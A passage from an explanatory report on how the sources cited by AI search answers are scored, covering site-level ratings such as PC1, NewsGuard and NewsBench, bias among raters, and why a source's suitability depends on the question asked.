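An answer that cites both pages has an average PC1 score of 0.90, the same as an answer that cites only the column. An answer that cites only the microbiologist's page has no score. A developer who tuned the system to raise its score would therefore keep the column, which gives the wrong advice. SourceBench, which rates pages, could lower the column's rating for accuracy, though the newspaper's reputation would partly offset this.

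Reviewers in Einarsson and colleagues' study flagged Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. One reviewer flagged a personal blog that gave no references but was written by an expert with long experience, and commented that its reliability was a matter of judgement.

Site ratings are still useful for comparing systems over thousands of citations, because experts can't read that many pages. But they mislead if one system tends to cite opinion columns and another cites news reports from the same newspapers, since both get the same score. Separate scores for parts of a site, like the one for Facebook's news section, would help if raters supplied them for opinion pages.

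### Who rates the raters?

The conservative Washington Free Beacon criticised NewsGuard for giving the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* 44.5 points and the American conservative outlet Newsmax only 20. Both scores are below 60, the cut-off for a reliable site, so a study that only sorts sites by this cut-off would treat the two outlets alike, but a study that averages the scores would not. NewsBench would flag *China Daily* for state control, which NewsGuard's single number does not show separately.

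Lin and colleagues found that the six lists mostly rank sites in a similar order, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. The lists agree less about where the cut-off for low quality should be. At a cut-off of 0.60, 80 per cent of the sites on a list by professional fact-checkers would count as low quality, but only 29 per cent of those on the list by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers had chosen mostly poor sites. Combining lists reduces the influence of any one rater's bias, but a bias that all of them share remains. When Xu and colleagues used a measure based on links between news sites instead of expert opinion, the AI Overviews had no significant advantage or disadvantage. However, PC1 also gave them a lead of only 0.005 on the sites that this measure covers.

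Einarsson and colleagues accept that readers could see their reviewers, who are specialists in European affairs, as favouring the EU, although they asked the reviewers to judge sources and not conclusions. They found some support for the reviewers' flags in a national survey. The two outlets with the most nationalist audiences were both flagged, and the public rated the heavily flagged outlets low for political independence. But a survey of audiences does not show whether a particular article is accurate. Einarsson and colleagues are also wary of lists of approved sources for public services, because whoever maintains such a list gains editorial power over what citizens read.

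### Type, quality and the question asked

NewsBench classifies a source by type and state control, but does not rate the quality of the individual page. In the rice example, the agency's outdated page would probably count as a primary source even though it recommends three days. The type can sometimes help identify a weak source. On a question about liberals' views of gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited the blog of an online ammunition shop, and Forum AI contrasts this with stronger answers that relied on polling organisations and court documents. Forum AI also says that commercial sources are not automatically a problem. A shop's page may be the best evidence of what the shop charges.

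The same source can therefore suit one question and not another. A reviewer in Iceland flagged a page when an answer used it as evidence for a fact, but considered it very suitable for a question about what people were saying in public debate. *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, would be reasonable evidence of how the Chinese government wants readers to see a dispute, but it is less suited to explaining what form of government the United States has, which is what Claude cited it for.

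A fixed rating for each site cannot reflect this. PC1 has no score for nfl.com because it is a sports league's site, not a news outlet, yet few sources could be better for the dates of the league's draft. Wilde and colleagues plan to deduct points for sources used outside their area of competence, but the current score does not.
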